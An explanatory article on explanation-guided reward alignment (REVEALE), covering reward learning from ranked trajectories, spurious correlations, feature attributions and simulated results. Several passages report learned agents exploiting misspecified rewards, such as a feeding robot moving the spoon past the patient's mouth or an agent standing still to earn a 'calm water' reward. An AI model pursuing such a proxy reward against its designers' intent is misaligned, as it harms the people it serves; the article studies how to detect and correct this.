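# Explanation-guided reward alignment: using explanations to find and correct misspecified rewards

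## Why a learned reward can fit its data and still be wrong

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions. When it learns its goals from examples, as a rule that scores each situation, the rule can agree with every example and still differ from what people intended. Explanation-guided reward alignment is a method for checking and correcting the rule. A tester, either a person or another program, looks at what went into a particular score and accepts or rejects it, and the agent uses the verdict to revise the rule.

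*Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) introduces the problem with the example of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian who is walking two dogs. In the car's training data, the driver always stops for people crossing with dogs, and no dog appears without a person. At least four rules fit this data: stop for pedestrians and ignore dogs, stop for pedestrians with dogs, stop for pedestrians or dogs, and stop for every object, including leaves and plastic bags. The intended rule is "pedestrians or dogs", but the data doesn't favor it over the other three. A car that learns "pedestrians with dogs" instead might not stop for a dog alone.

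Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein first presented the method in *REVEALE*, at the SafeAI workshop of AAAI 2023. A fuller paper, which uses the same name for the method, followed later that year at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI).

### Learning a reward from rankings

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, and its features are the entries in that description, such as whether a pedestrian is ahead and whether a dog is ahead. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent looks for the policy that gives the highest total reward, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

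Engineers can write a reward function by hand, but Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that this is hard and that an optimizer can exploit the result in undesirable ways. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function from examples of behavior and then computes a policy from it. Learning a reward function is attractive because the function also scores situations that nobody demonstrated, but the car's trouble with lone dogs arises in just those situations.

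REVEALE learns from ranked trajectories, which are pairs of recorded state sequences labeled with which one is better. Neither sequence has to be good. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) explain in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* why rankings can be more informative than a demonstration of the best behavior. A reward function can score the expert's policy highest and still give a mediocre policy and a terrible one the same score. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration, but it can't fit a strict ranking.

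To turn rankings into probabilities, REVEALE borrows a formula from B-REX (Bayesian Reward Extrapolation), which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*:

P(D | R) = ∏ exp(β R(τ⁺)) / [exp(β R(τ⁺)) + exp(β R(τ⁻))]

Here D is the dataset and R is one candidate reward function. In each pair, τ⁺ is the better trajectory and τ⁻ the worse, and ∏ multiplies the fractions for all pairs in D. R(τ) is the sum of the rewards of the states in τ. The parameter β ≥ 0 expresses confidence in the rankings. At β = 0, every fraction equals one half, so the rankings have no effect. As β approaches infinity, the product approaches zero if R puts even one pair in the wrong order. Each fraction follows the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for the probability that a judge prefers one item to another, given a score for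 each.

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a reward function R given the data D as proportional to P(D | R) P(R), where the prior P(R) is the probability of R before any data. The agent adopts the most probable candidate. B-REX also needs less computation than earlier Bayesian methods, which had to solve a full planning problem for each candidate. It only adds up rewards along recorded trajectories, and Brown, Coleman and their co-authors drew 100,000 candidates in five minutes on a laptop.

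### Three rewards with the same fit

Consider a simpler car whose states have two features, pedestrian and dog, each 1 when present in the car's path and 0 when absent. Let the reward score the act of driving on without stopping, as a weighted sum of the two features. Three possible pairs of weights give these scores:

| Weights (pedestrian, dog) | Nobody ahead | Pedestrian with dog | Lone dog | Lone pedestrian |
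|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−10, 0) | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| (−5, −5) | 0 | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| (0, −10) | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 |

The three rows are identical in the first two situations, which are the only ones in the training data. If the intended reward is (−5, −5), the other two are wrong, because a car with the weights (−10, 0) has no reason to brake for a lone dog, and a car with (0, −10) has no reason to brake for a lone pedestrian.

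The B-REX formula does not separate the three candidates either. Suppose that in the better trajectory of a pair the car stops, for a total reward of 0, and in the worse one it drives on once, for a total of −10. With β = 0.1, the fraction is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, for all three pairs of weights. Each additional ranking like this multiplies all three likelihoods by the same number, so the candidates keep the relative probabilities that the prior gave them, however large the dataset is.

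So the choice depends on the prior. A bell-shaped prior centered on zero, a common choice, would favor (−5, −5), because it disfavors one large weight more than two smaller weights with the same total. This works here only by luck, since if the second feature had been "leash" instead of "dog", the same prior would have put half of the penalty on leashes.

Mahmud and colleagues call the set of all reward functions that order every pair correctly the data-consistent reward set. Reward ambiguity is the size of this set, measured as a count if there are finitely many candidates or as a volume if the weights vary continuously. In the two-feature case, each ranking requires only that the two weights sum to less than zero. The weights (−15, 5) also satisfy this condition, but they would reward the car for driving at lone dogs.

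The volume measure comes from Brown, Goo and Niekum, who cap the length of the weight vector at one to keep the volume finite. Each ranking then makes a flat cut through the space of possible weights and rules out everything on one side. They proved that k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100)) random cuts suffice to remove x percent of the ambiguity, so seven cuts are enough for 99 percent. But they concede that nobody can draw random cuts on the true reward in practice, and the car's data are far from random. Every ranking of the kind described makes the same cut, so the first removes half of the space and later ones remove nothing more.

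### Features that always co-occur and features that never appear

Two of the simulated worlds in which Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE isolate different causes of ambiguity. DogWalk is the car example: people and dogs always appear together in the data. This is a spurious correlation, meaning that the features go together in training but can come apart later. The rankings constrain the combined weight of the two features and leave its division open. (Two additive weights cannot express "pedestrians with dogs", so DogWalk includes a separate feature for the combination.)

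LavaLand is a grid of different terrains in which the lava feature is always 0 during training. The reward function's weight on lava is therefore always multiplied by zero, so a weight of +100 fits the data as well as one of −100. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general rule that comparisons identify differences in reward only over the range of cases they cover. An agent trained in LavaLand may have no penalty for lava, whereas the car in DogWalk has a penalty but may have attached it to the wrong thing. LavaLand is close to the problem of negative side effects, which are undesired effects of an agent's actions that its model leaves out. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein had worked on that problem earlier.

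Spurious correlations can be hard to foresee. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses grid tasks in which the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and calms when it stands still. In recordings where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success. The learned reward may then favor calm water instead of reaching the goal, and the agent can earn it by standing still anywhere. Repeated runs of the same training procedure sometimes produced a reward for the real goal and sometimes one for calm water.

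Testing a learned reward on rankings held back from training can fail to reveal that the reward is wrong. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward functions on 52,326 synthetic comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. In a task where a robot spoon-feeds a patient, the learned reward predicted 97.6 percent of the held-out comparisons correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded in only 60 percent of attempts, against 99 percent for a robot trained on the true reward. In a task about scratching an itch, the learned reward predicted 92.8 percent of the held-out comparisons correctly, but the robot trained on it succeeded in only 1.3 percent of attempts.

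The feeding robot went wrong because nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. In that region, the distance from spoon to mouth and the signed difference between their positions shrink together. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head. The bad behavior scored 277 under the learned reward and the good behavior scored 124, so the fault was in the reward, not in the training that followed. Both causes seem to be at work here, since the two quantities were correlated in the recorded states and the recordings lacked states that would have broken the correlation.

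More recordings of the same kind would not have helped much. Mahmud and colleagues argue that additional trajectories from the same source may not contain the missing information, and in their simulations accuracy stops improving as the dataset grows. Collecting different trajectories does help when it is possible, but someone has to think of the missing case first, and demonstrating it may be dangerous, as with a dog running loose in traffic.

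Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about language models in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*. They studied models that learn from pairs of answers with the preferred one marked. An answer's length or its agreement with the user can predict whether it is preferred without making it better. They split the loss in performance after deployment into a part that shrinks as data accumulate and a part that depends on how much weight the model puts on such features. If the correlation between these features and preference changes, the second part persists no matter how much training data there is. Their proofs cover a simplified class of models with small score differences, but they found the same pattern in experiments with neural networks.

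One remedy is to add ties to the data, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in the spurious feature. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) builds these pairs with a known transformation that changes the spurious feature and leaves the rest of the answer roughly the same. This works for a feature somebody has already identified, such as length.

### Explaining the reward at a familiar state

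REVEALE requires less foresight from the people involved. The tester picks a state from the training data, such as the pedestrian with the dogs, and the agent reports its reward there and a feature attribution, which lists how much each feature contributed. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) gives an invented example for the rule "pedestrians with dogs", in which the reward is −0.1 and the contributions are 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for other objects. The low contribution from the dogs shows that the car would misjudge a dog alone, even though it handles this state correctly. If the tester rejects the explanation, the agent revises its reward and the tester starts questioning it again.

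In the two-feature case, each feature's contribution at the familiar state equals its weight, so the explanations (−10, 0) and (−5, −5) differ even though their totals agree. An explanation of a lava-free state can also show how the reward treats lava, because one form of attribution gives the rate at which the reward changes with each feature, and that rate exists even where the feature is absent. This only works if the state description includes lava as a feature.

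The agent explains its reward, not its actions. All three cars in the table brake for a pedestrian with a dog because driving on scores −10, but the cars differ in how that score came about. Explaining only the reward also has a limitation. A policy depends on the agent's model of how the world responds to its actions as well as on the reward, and approving the reward does not correct errors in that model.

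The tester only needs to know that dogs matter in their own right, and doesn't need to have thought of lone dogs. This still assumes there is an intended reward to compare against, and Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) dispute in *Expectation Alignment* that there always is one. They call a reward function misspecified when a policy that is optimal for it fails to meet the user's expectations. In their example, one switch leads to a safe outcome and another to an unsafe one, and the supervisor has mixed them up. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor sends the machine to the wrong outcome, so no single reward function is correct both in the world as the supervisor pictures it and in the real one. The example seems to depend on rewarding switch presses. REVEALE scores states, and a high score for the safe outcome itself would be right despite the mix-up. But the tester still judges the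 learned reward against their own idea of a good one, and a tester who wrongly believes that dogs never leave their owners might well approve (−10, 0).

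## How REVEALE tests and corrects a reward

A verdict on an explanation is only useful if the agent can turn it into a change in the reward. Mahmud and colleagues call their procedure for this iterative learning and verification of reward (ILV). It starts with the ranked trajectories and a set of test states from those trajectories, which the tester selects or the program draws at random. It then repeats five steps:

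1. The agent computes the most probable reward function, given the rankings and all feedback so far. In the first round there is no feedback, so this is the reward that B-REX would pick.
2. At each test state, the agent reports its reward and a feature attribution.
3. The tester approves or rejects the explanation. The agent stores an approved explanation as if the tester had written it.
4. After a rejection, the tester can write an oracle explanation, which is the exact attribution that the intended reward would produce. Otherwise, the agent draws a different reward function from its current probability distribution and explains the same state with it. The tester picks the better of the two explanations, and the agent can add more alternatives if the tester can't tell them apart.
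5. If the tester rejected anything, the agent updates its probabilities and goes back to step 1. ILV stops when every explanation passes.

The update adds one factor to Bayes' rule:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) P(D | R) P(R)

Here C is the feedback on explanations, and the last two factors are the likelihood and prior from B-REX. P(C | R) is zero if R violates any piece of feedback, and otherwise it is the same constant for every R. To satisfy an oracle explanation, R must produce exactly that explanation at that state. To satisfy a ranked pair, R must produce an explanation closer to the one the tester chose than to the other. The feedback therefore gives some of B-REX's candidate rewards zero probability and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

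### Three ways to explain a reward

A gradient explanation gives, for each feature, the rate at which the reward changes as the feature increases, with its sign. A linear reward has the form

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s)

where φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in state s, wᵢ is its weight and d is the number of features. Raising φᵢ by one unit changes the reward by wᵢ, whatever the state, so the gradient is the weight vector w itself. The car with weights (−10, 0) therefore gives the explanation (−10, 0) everywhere. This also means that extra test states add nothing when the reward is linear and the explanations are gradients, since the tester would see the same numbers each time.

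A saliency map drops the signs, so for a linear reward it is |w|. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced these maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to rank pixels by their influence on an image classifier's score for a class such as "dog". They used the maps to locate objects in pictures, where it matters little whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the score. In a reward, the sign matters because it determines whether an agent seeks lava or avoids it.

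LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no access to a model's internals. It makes variants of one input by switching some features off, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, with more weight on the variants closest to the original (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*). The formula's coefficients are the explanation. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data, but LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host".

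Mahmud and colleagues treat LIME and the gradient as interchangeable for linear rewards. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved a slightly weaker result, that the explanations LIME's default version for tabular data gives of a linear function are proportional to the function's coefficients. The scaling factor does not matter when the agent compares explanations only by direction, as in the analysis of linear rewards, but it would matter for a measure that also depends on size.

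### One comparison, worked through

Suppose the intended weights for pedestrian and dog are (−5, −5) and the agent's best guess is (−10, 0). The tester sees that the dog has zero weight and rejects the explanation. The agent then offers (−4, −6) as an alternative.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The intended weights have a cosine similarity of 50 / (7.07 × 7.21), or about 0.98, with (−4, −6) and 50 / (7.07 × 10), or about 0.71, with (−10, 0), so the tester chooses (−4, −6).

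The agent doesn't know the intended weights, only the choice. It keeps every w that would have led to the same choice. Writing e₁ for the preferred explanation and e₂ for the other, the condition is

w·e₁ / (|w| |e₁|) > w·e₂ / (|w| |e₂|)

Multiplying both sides by |w| and writing ê for a vector scaled to length 1 gives

w·(ê₁ − ê₂) > 0

This is a half-space constraint, the same kind that a ranking of trajectories gives. Here ê₁ is (−0.555, −0.832) and ê₂ is (−1, 0), so the condition is 0.445w₁ − 0.832w₂ > 0. It removes (−10, 0) but keeps (0, −10), which corresponds to the car that ignores lone pedestrians. A second comparison, in which the tester prefers (−4, −6) to (0, −10), adds the condition −0.555w₁ + 0.168w₂ > 0.

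| Weights | First condition | Second condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−5, −5) | 1.93 | 1.93 | kept |
| (−10, 0) | −4.45 | 5.55 | removed by the first comparison |
| (0, −10) | 8.32 | −1.68 | removed by the second comparison |

After both comparisons, the two weights must be negative, and the dog's weight must be between about 0.54 and 3.3 times the pedestrian's. Every remaining reward therefore penalizes driving at a lone dog and driving at a lone pedestrian. The original rankings couldn't have ensured this, no matter how many there were. The comparisons still don't distinguish (−5, −5) from (−4, −6). They also can't distinguish (−5, −5) from (−1, −1), because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length, but multiplying a reward function by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best.

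### What the four propositions establish

Mahmud and colleagues support ILV with four propositions. One, a correctness guarantee, states that as β approaches infinity, any reward that misorders a ranked pair of trajectories or fails a test gets probability zero. With ranked explanations, the formula alone doesn't fully guarantee this, because the weights (−8, −5) satisfy both comparisons above, yet a strict tester might reject them. The stopping rule ensures that the final reward passes, but none of the propositions shows that the loop must stop. A reward that passes every test may still not match the tester's intent, so the paper distinguishes a "solution" from an "optimal solution".

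Another proposition states that one oracle gradient explanation removes all ambiguity from a linear reward. This is true only because the gradient is the weight vector, so a tester who provides it gives the agent the whole reward function (except its overall scale, if the agent compares only directions). Mahmud and colleagues present this as an ideal case and note that such feedback is hard to collect outside simple domains.

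An oracle saliency map shows the size of each weight but not its sign, so weights of +5 and −5 on lava look the same. With d features, this leaves up to 2^d candidates. Rankings can determine some of the signs. In the car example, the sizes (5, 5) allow four candidates, and only (−5, −5) has the negative sum that the rankings require. But if the intended weights were (−8, −2), the rankings would also allow (−8, 2), which rewards driving at lone dogs. In LavaLand, the rankings don't determine the sign of the lava weight.

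The remaining proposition concerns ranked explanations, which Mahmud and colleagues consider a more realistic kind of feedback. It applies Brown, Goo and Niekum's formula for random cuts to comparisons of random gradient explanations. By that formula, seven comparisons should again remove 99 percent of the ambiguity in expectation.

The formula assumes that each comparison halves the set of remaining rewards, which looks too optimistic. Brown, Goo and Niekum assume in their proof that each wrong reward is spread uniformly across the cuts, which would make all wrong rewards equally easy to remove. But the true weights decide which side of a cut the agent keeps, and a reward close to the true one is nearly always on that side. For example, few random cuts separate (−5, −6) from (−5, −5).

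With two features, the expected share left is easy to calculate. Only the direction of w matters, so each candidate is a point on a circle. Take a wrong direction at an angle θ from the true one, with θ between 0 and π. A random line through the center separates the two with probability θ/π, so the wrong direction survives k comparisons with probability (1 − θ/π)^k. Since θ is uniform for directions spread evenly around the circle, substituting t = θ/π gives the average:

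∫₀¹ (1 − t)^k dt = 1 / (k + 1)

After seven comparisons, the expected share left is 1/8, or 12.5 percent, while the halving formula gives 0.8 percent. Reducing the expected share by 99 percent takes 99 comparisons. The gap narrows as features are added (with three, about 6 percent is left after seven comparisons), but the average never falls below the formula's figure.

Mahmud and colleagues caution that real explanations may not be random vectors. This could help, because ILV draws its alternatives from rewards not yet ruled out, and comparing two of those always rules out at least the loser. Suppose we start from the half of the circle that the rankings leave, draw both explanations at random from the directions that remain, and treat the true direction as equally likely to be any of them. Each comparison then leaves 7/12 of the remaining directions on average, and seven comparisons leave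 about 2 percent of that half. ILV pairs its best guess with a random remaining reward, so this is only a rough guide to its speed.

### When the tester makes a mistake

All four propositions assume correct feedback. Under the all-or-nothing rule, one wrong answer is enough to rule out the true reward. If the tester in the example had picked (−10, 0) over (−4, −6) by accident, the probability of the weights (−5, −5) would have dropped to zero, and no later answer could have raised it. A tester who is right 95 percent of the time has less than a 4 percent chance of answering 64 comparisons without an error. Approving an explanation that is only close to correct can also rule out the true reward, because the agent treats an approved explanation as exact. If the tester approves (−4, −6) as close enough, the agent rules out (−5, −5). In their 2024 paper, Mahmud and colleagues list guarantees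 that allow for an imperfect tester as future work.

The version of REVEALE for neural networks is more forgiving. Estimating the most probable network under hard constraints takes too much computation, so the agent trains the network to minimize a sum of two losses:

L = L_D + λL_E

The data loss L_D is the negative logarithm of the B-REX likelihood, so it is small when the network orders the trajectories correctly. The explanation loss L_E measures disagreement with the feedback, and λ sets how much this counts. As Mahmud and colleagues point out in the workshop paper, setting λ to zero gives back ordinary learning from rankings. For oracle explanations, L_E is the total distance between the network's explanations and the tester's. For ranked explanations, each pair contributes

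−log [ exp(−αD₁) / (exp(−αD₁) + exp(−αD₂)) ]

where D₁ is the distance from the network's explanation to the preferred one, D₂ is the distance to the other, and α ≥ 0 controls how sharply the loss reacts to the difference. Minimizing it pulls the network's explanation toward the preferred one and away from the other.

The fraction inside the logarithm works like a probability for the tester's answer. For the pair in the car example, with α = 10 and one minus the cosine similarity as the distance, the intended weights give the correct answer a probability of about 0.94 and the wrong one about 0.06. A mistake therefore counts heavily against the true reward, but later answers can outweigh it. The same soft rule could also work for linear rewards.

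*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) had already used a soft rule of this kind for linear rewards. Its program shows a person two driving trajectories and asks which is better and which feature was most responsible for the preference. These feature queries can also separate rewards that rankings cannot. If someone prefers the car that stopped for a pedestrian with a dog and names the dog as the reason, (−10, 0) becomes less likely, and nobody has to record a dog on its own. The program picks the questions expected to narrow down the weights the most, whereas ILV has no such rule for choosing test states. In a study, ten participants chose the trajectory learned with feature queries over the one learned from comparisons alone 74 percent of the time.

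A person answering a feature query has to supply the reason, while a REVEALE tester can choose between complete explanations that the agent proposes. A ranked explanation involves all the weights at once, but the tester has to judge a whole list of numbers. Both methods need features that people can understand. Mahmud and colleagues consider REVEALE's main advantage to be that it handles non-linear rewards, which the feature-query method doesn't cover.

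### Explanations of non-linear rewards

With a non-linear reward, the gradient can change from state to state, and an explanation at a familiar state need not hold at a distant one. Let p and q be 1 when a pedestrian or a dog is ahead and 0 otherwise, and consider two penalties for driving on:

- "Pedestrian with dog": R = −10 · max(0, p + q − 1)
- "Pedestrian or dog": R = −10 · min(1, p + q)

Both rules give 0 on an empty road and −10 for a pedestrian with a dog, so they fit the training data equally well. For a lone dog, the first gives 0 and the second −10. But at the training state where both are present, the gradient of "pedestrian with dog" is (−10, −10), while the gradient of "pedestrian or dog" is (0, 0) because either one alone is enough for the full penalty. A tester who expects dogs to matter would therefore approve the wrong rule and reject the intended one. LIME also fails to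 distinguish the rules if it weights all four combinations of p and q equally, since its coefficients are then (−5, −5) for both.

A simulated tester that computes the exact gradient of the intended reward would still choose correctly here, because it would look for (0, 0). People who read the numbers as a measure of importance could choose wrongly. Adding a separate feature for "pedestrian with dog", as the DogWalk simulation does, avoids this problem by making the rule linear again, but someone has to think of that feature first.

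Both penalties are piecewise linear, like the networks in REVEALE's non-linear experiments, and a gradient describes only the piece that contains the test state. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, describe this as a well-understood failure of local methods. More elaborate attributions may be worse, since Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that for reasonably flexible models, a popular family of methods that includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at whether a model depends on a feature near a given input. They suggest querying the model many times instead. For the car, this would mean deleting the pedestrian from the familiar state and reading the reward for the dog alone. That one query would distinguish the two rules, but with many features there are too many combinations to try them all.

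### Testing without repair

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) built a method around such queries. They wanted a "driver's test" that a person could give to any agent with as few questions as possible. The test detects a misaligned agent but doesn't correct it, whereas REVEALE uses the answers to a failed test to revise the reward.

The two methods also have different standards for passing. In value alignment verification, an agent passes if every policy that is optimal for its own reward is also optimal for the person's. Weights of (−4, −6) would pass if they never led to a worse decision than (−5, −5). An oracle explanation in REVEALE requires an exact match, so it would rule out (−4, −6) even in that case.

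Brown and colleagues show that one question is enough for linear rewards if the agent can report its weights. If it can only report rewards for particular states, the tester needs at most one state per feature, but the states have to vary independently. They don't in the car's training data, where every state with a pedestrian and a dog gives the same equation, w₁ + w₂ = −10. To separate the weights, the tester would have to ask about a lone dog. REVEALE's clearest advantage in the linear case is that an explanation gives both weights at a familiar state.

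Mahmud and colleagues go further and claim that value alignment verification can't check behavior in novel situations. This seems too strong, because the weights of a linear reward determine its value in any state, so a question about the weights covers novel states too. Brown and colleagues also proved that two test environments are enough to verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments with the same states and reward. The proof assumes a tester who can construct any environment and observe the agent's complete optimal policy in it, which is far from what people can do in practice. In a driving simulator, their best tests reached 100 percent accuracy with simulated preferences, but a pilot test built from real people's preferences reached 72 percent.

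## What the tests show, in simulation and with people

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE in five small simulated worlds. In each world, the training data fit both the intended reward and at least one wrong reward.

- WaterWorld is a grid of ground and water, with a penalty for stepping into water. The water stays in the same cells throughout training, so a learned reward may penalize those cells instead of the water.
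- DogWalk is the car example.
- LavaLand is the grid where lava appears only after training.
- AVNav is a route-planning task. The car should prefer roads with few potholes, few accidents and a good mobile signal, but in the training data the roads with a good signal also tend to have bad accident records.
- CoinRush is a grid where the agent collects coins and avoids enemies, which keep the same colors in training and can change them in the tests.

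The first three worlds have linear rewards. The last two have non-linear rewards, which the agent represents with a four-layer neural network. The baselines, which learn from ranked trajectories alone, are B-REX for the linear rewards and T-REX for the non-linear ones. T-REX is an earlier method that Brown and co-authors designed for neural networks. All results are averages over 60 random seeds, each with a new dataset.

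Mahmud and colleagues first checked whether the baselines needed more data. They varied the number of trajectories from 2 to 2,048 and measured how often the learned reward correctly ranked pairs of trajectories from the test worlds. Accuracy stopped rising beyond 128 trajectories for B-REX and 1,024 for T-REX, so they used those numbers in the other experiments.

They chose the amount of feedback in a similar way. Accuracy peaked at 64 ranked explanations for linear rewards and 256 for non-linear ones. Accuracy and ambiguity are different measures, but 64 is far more than the seven comparisons calculated with the halving formula, which fits the suspicion that the formula is too optimistic.

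All the methods, including the baselines, ranked their training trajectories almost perfectly. The differences appeared in the test worlds, where the start positions and the hazards had moved. The table gives the average reward there:

| World | Baseline | Ranked gradient explanations | Ranked saliency maps | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
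| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| AVNav | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

With ranked gradient explanations, the agent came within 1 percent of the optimum in four worlds and closed about two thirds of the gap in AVNav. The worst runs also improved. In AVNav, the worst result rose from −24.0 with the baseline to −4.7 with ranked gradients.

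Average reward can hide dangerous behavior, so Mahmud and colleagues also counted how often the agents avoided hazards. Agents with gradient or LIME explanations did well in WaterWorld and LavaLand but ran into hazards about 11 percent of the time in DogWalk. This is hard to reconcile with a nearly optimal average reward, since each encounter is supposed to carry a large penalty, unless even the optimal policy can't avoid some of them.

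The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because REVEALE received 64 or 256 answers about the intended reward that the baselines didn't get. More rankings from the same source wouldn't have helped the baselines, but a few rankings that included a lone dog might have. The feature queries of Basu and colleagues might have helped too, but the experiments included neither. They show that feedback on explanations can supply the missing information, but not that it takes the least effort.

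### Why saliency maps made the car worse

In DogWalk, feedback on saliency maps led to an average reward of −15.6, far below the −4.19 of a baseline with no feedback. Saliency maps don't show the sign of a weight, so the feedback rules out a weight near zero on dogs but allows a large positive one. A large positive weight rewards the car for seeking dogs out, whereas a car with a weight near zero hits a lone dog only if it happens to be in the way.

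In WaterWorld, the only question was whether the water or the location mattered, and saliency maps did as well as gradients. Mahmud and colleagues conclude from the accuracy of the rankings that REVEALE improves on the baselines with any type of explanation, but the average reward in DogWalk contradicts this.

The same failure appears in the earlier workshop paper by Mahmud and colleagues, which used 256 trajectories for linear rewards. Saliency maps scored −13.5 there, and the baseline scored −6.10. In LavaLand, the paper's saliency maps averaged −5.5, halfway between the optimum of −2.5 and the worst run of −8.5. An agent that picked the sign of the lava weight at random would average about the same.

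The two papers' results differ most on CoinRush. In the workshop version, the baseline already earned 33.30 out of a possible 35.00, and ranked LIME explanations lowered this to 32.00. In the later paper, the baseline earned nothing, and ranked LIME explanations raised the reward to the optimum. The later paper doesn't explain the change, so the CoinRush results deserve less weight than those from the other worlds.

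### A tester who never errs

Neither 2023 paper reports a study with people. Both assume accurate feedback, and their analysis also assumes that the tester and the agent measure the similarity of two explanations the same way. A human tester would have to compare lists of numbers 64 times for a linear reward and 256 times for a non-linear one. How often people would choose wrongly is unknown, and even one mistake can matter for linear rewards.

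The simulated states also had few features, all easy to understand. A state in DogWalk has five: location, human, dog, human with dog, and harmless objects. *Tell my why*, a 2024 paper on learning from preferences, argues that the method only works where people can understand the features. Many robots have states that mix readings from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors, and few people could judge the weight given to one of those readings.

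The alternative in *Tell my why* is to let people mark the moments in a trajectory that mattered for their preference. Training then pushes the reward model's gradients to be large at those moments. With an error-free simulated tester, this clearly sped up learning in one of three simulated robot tasks, while the confidence intervals overlapped in the other two. It also helped in several tests with simulated human mistakes, but this paper has no human participants either. Marking moments is easier than judging features but gives less information. For example, if someone marks the moment when a car meets a pedestrian with a dog, the mark doesn't show whether the pedestrian or the dog mattered.

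### Doubts about feature attributions

REVEALE depends on people noticing a fault when they look at an attribution. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this for image classifiers in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted a cue, such as a hospital tag on X-rays, in one class of training images, so the classifier came to rely on it. They then compared the classifier's attributions with an ideal attribution that highlights only the cue.

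On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty classifier's gradient maps had a similarity of 0.65 to the ideal, but the maps of a sound classifier, which ignored the tag, scored 0.56. A person who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily mistake the sound classifier for the faulty one. When the cue was a blurred background, which is less visible, none of the attribution methods worked reliably.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4. With SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, it was 3, whether or not the participants had heard about possible spurious cues. Only one group clearly rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2. These participants knew about the cues and saw explanations that measure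 how much a model depends on a concept the user names in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replied that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations, and proposed another way to measure this. More recent evidence is mixed. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs using images with a watermark mostly on the dogs, equally often on both, or on neither. The first group's performance fell when the watermark stopped predicting the animal, which showed that these classifiers had used it.

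Yet all five attribution methods gave watermarked areas roughly twice the average importance in all three conditions. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3 percent. The maps seem to have reflected how bright or sharp parts of the picture were much more than what the classifier had learned.

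Newer methods can find some planted cues that older ones miss. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), a classifier learned to recognize sunglasses by a small white circle. The first attribution map highlighted ordinary features, but up to five rounds of refinement against the classifier moved the map toward the circle. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) traced predictions back to regions of particular training images and found shortcuts that conventional attributions did not expose. In the sunglasses test, though, the researchers knew where the circle was, so they could tell whether the refinement had worked.

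Correcting a known shortcut may be easier than finding one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared correction methods for image classifiers with little training data. Methods that use explanations generally did better than the others. However, a tool that groups attribution maps to find the shortcut worked poorly when the features were complex or the exceptions were rare.

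These findings apply only partly to REVEALE. The gradient of a linear reward is its list of weights, so a feature that the reward ignores always gets a zero, and the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found can't occur. The tester also sees every feature by name, whereas the pixels that form a watermark in an image aren't labelled. The findings are a serious concern for rewards that a neural network computes from camera images, which neither 2023 paper tested.

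### Naming a feature to a human teacher

Some evidence with people comes from a related method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). A robot arm learns a linear reward from demonstrations of how to carry a mug across a table. If the mug's distance from a laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the teacher may not care about the laptop or may have been busy keeping the mug upright. The robot looks for features with unusually high variation, names them to the teacher and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

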